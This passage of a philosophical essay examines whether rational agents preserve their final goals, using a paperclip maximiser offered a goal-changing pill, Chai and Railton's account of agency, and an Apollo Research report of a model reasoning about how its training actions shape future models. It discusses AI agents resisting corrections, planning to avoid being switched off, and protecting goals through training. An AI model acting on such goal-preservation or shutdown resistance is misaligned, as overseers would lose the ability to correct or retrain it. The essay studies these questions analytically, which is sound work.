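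The implications depend on what aiming at the good involves. If it only means that agents see some good in what they pursue, a machine that sees paperclips as good will see the pill as a threat to something good. It would give up the goal if it stopped seeing any good in paperclips, but this reading doesn't imply that it ever will. If goodness is a standard that goals ought to meet, the machine's goal may fall short of it without the machine noticing or caring. Only an agent that actually pursues the good, and more strongly than it pursues paperclips, can be expected to take the pill when the fence needs mending.

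But this agent will want to preserve a goal too. It can treat paperclips, fences and forests as replaceable because it assesses them all by the good they do, but it can't treat its aim at the good that way. If the engineer offers it a pill that would make it indifferent to the good, it will usually see no good in taking the pill and will refuse, for much the same reason as the machine that wants only paperclips. High-brow agents may therefore revise their particular ends more readily than low-brow ones and still defend their aim at the good very firmly.

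If aiming at the good is constitutive of agency, whatever woke up on Tuesday after taking this second pill wouldn't be an agent at all, not even one with different goals. Taking it would be like taking a pill that caused a permanent coma. An agent could still have a good reason to take the second pill, as a soldier can have a good reason to jump on a grenade.

An engineer who hopes to correct a machine's goals might therefore prefer a machine that aims at the good, since it could accept corrections it judged to be improvements. But it would resist corrections it judged to be mistakes, and its judgment could be wrong in either case.

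### Goals that come from outside

Railton has since returned to the nature of agency with the computer scientist Joyce Chai. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) treats agency as a cluster of capacities that come in degrees. The basic ones include representing one's surroundings, having goals, making plans and learning when things don't turn out as expected. None of the basic capacities requires aiming at the good. A sponge larva that swims toward the light has a few of them, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a limited kind.

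Chai and Railton contrast natural agents with today's AI systems. People and other natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. For now, the goals of AI systems mostly come from outside, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go or an engineer gives a coding agent a task, and the system works out only the steps. Chai and Railton say that nothing in the general idea of agency requires this. They explain that natural agents differ because fixed responses demand less thought and work well in recurring circumstances, but leave an agent less able to adjust its goals when circumstances change.

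This makes it hard to argue that keeping one's final goals is part of being an agent, because the agents we know best keep changing theirs. But it doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser would benefit from doing the same. When a lake dries up, a fisherman who can come to care about farming is better off than one who can't, because he also wants to eat, feed his children and have something to do. An agent with only one final goal has no other wants that would make the change an improvement. Many human goals also change as the stamp collector's did, without anyone choosing the change, rather than through anything like a pill, so they tell us little about what an agent would choose.

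Chai and Railton do expect some convergence. They say that AI agents in general, like human agents, will care about having the freedom, security and resources they need to pursue their goals. This is close to Bostrom's list, though it leaves out keeping the goals themselves. Chai and Railton draw a more hopeful conclusion from it than he does. If a superintelligence tried to dominate everyone, it would threaten the plans of other AI agents as well as humans, so all of them would have an interest in rules of mutual restraint. This is a reasonable argument about agents of roughly equal strength, but it gives an agent that could already defeat all the others much less reason to accept the rules. Chai and Railton also warn that AI agents may form plans to stop people from interfering with their goals, including plans to avoid being switched off.

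There is some evidence of AI systems thinking about what will happen to their goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research described a model that sometimes considers, unprompted, how its actions in training will affect later models. It apparently does this to protect goals it thinks its developers want. A model could protect bad goals in the same way.

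This matters a good deal to anyone who has to retrain such a model, but it doesn't refute the timing problem. An agent can do something that rationality doesn't require, and Nora's week on the sofa didn't show that rationality allows her to intend to pass while refusing to study. Southan accepts that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. A model might do so because it thinks its developers would approve, or because it learned from human writing that people stand by what they care about. If another model let its developers replace its goals without resistance, that wouldn't show that the paperclip machine would be rational to take the pill.
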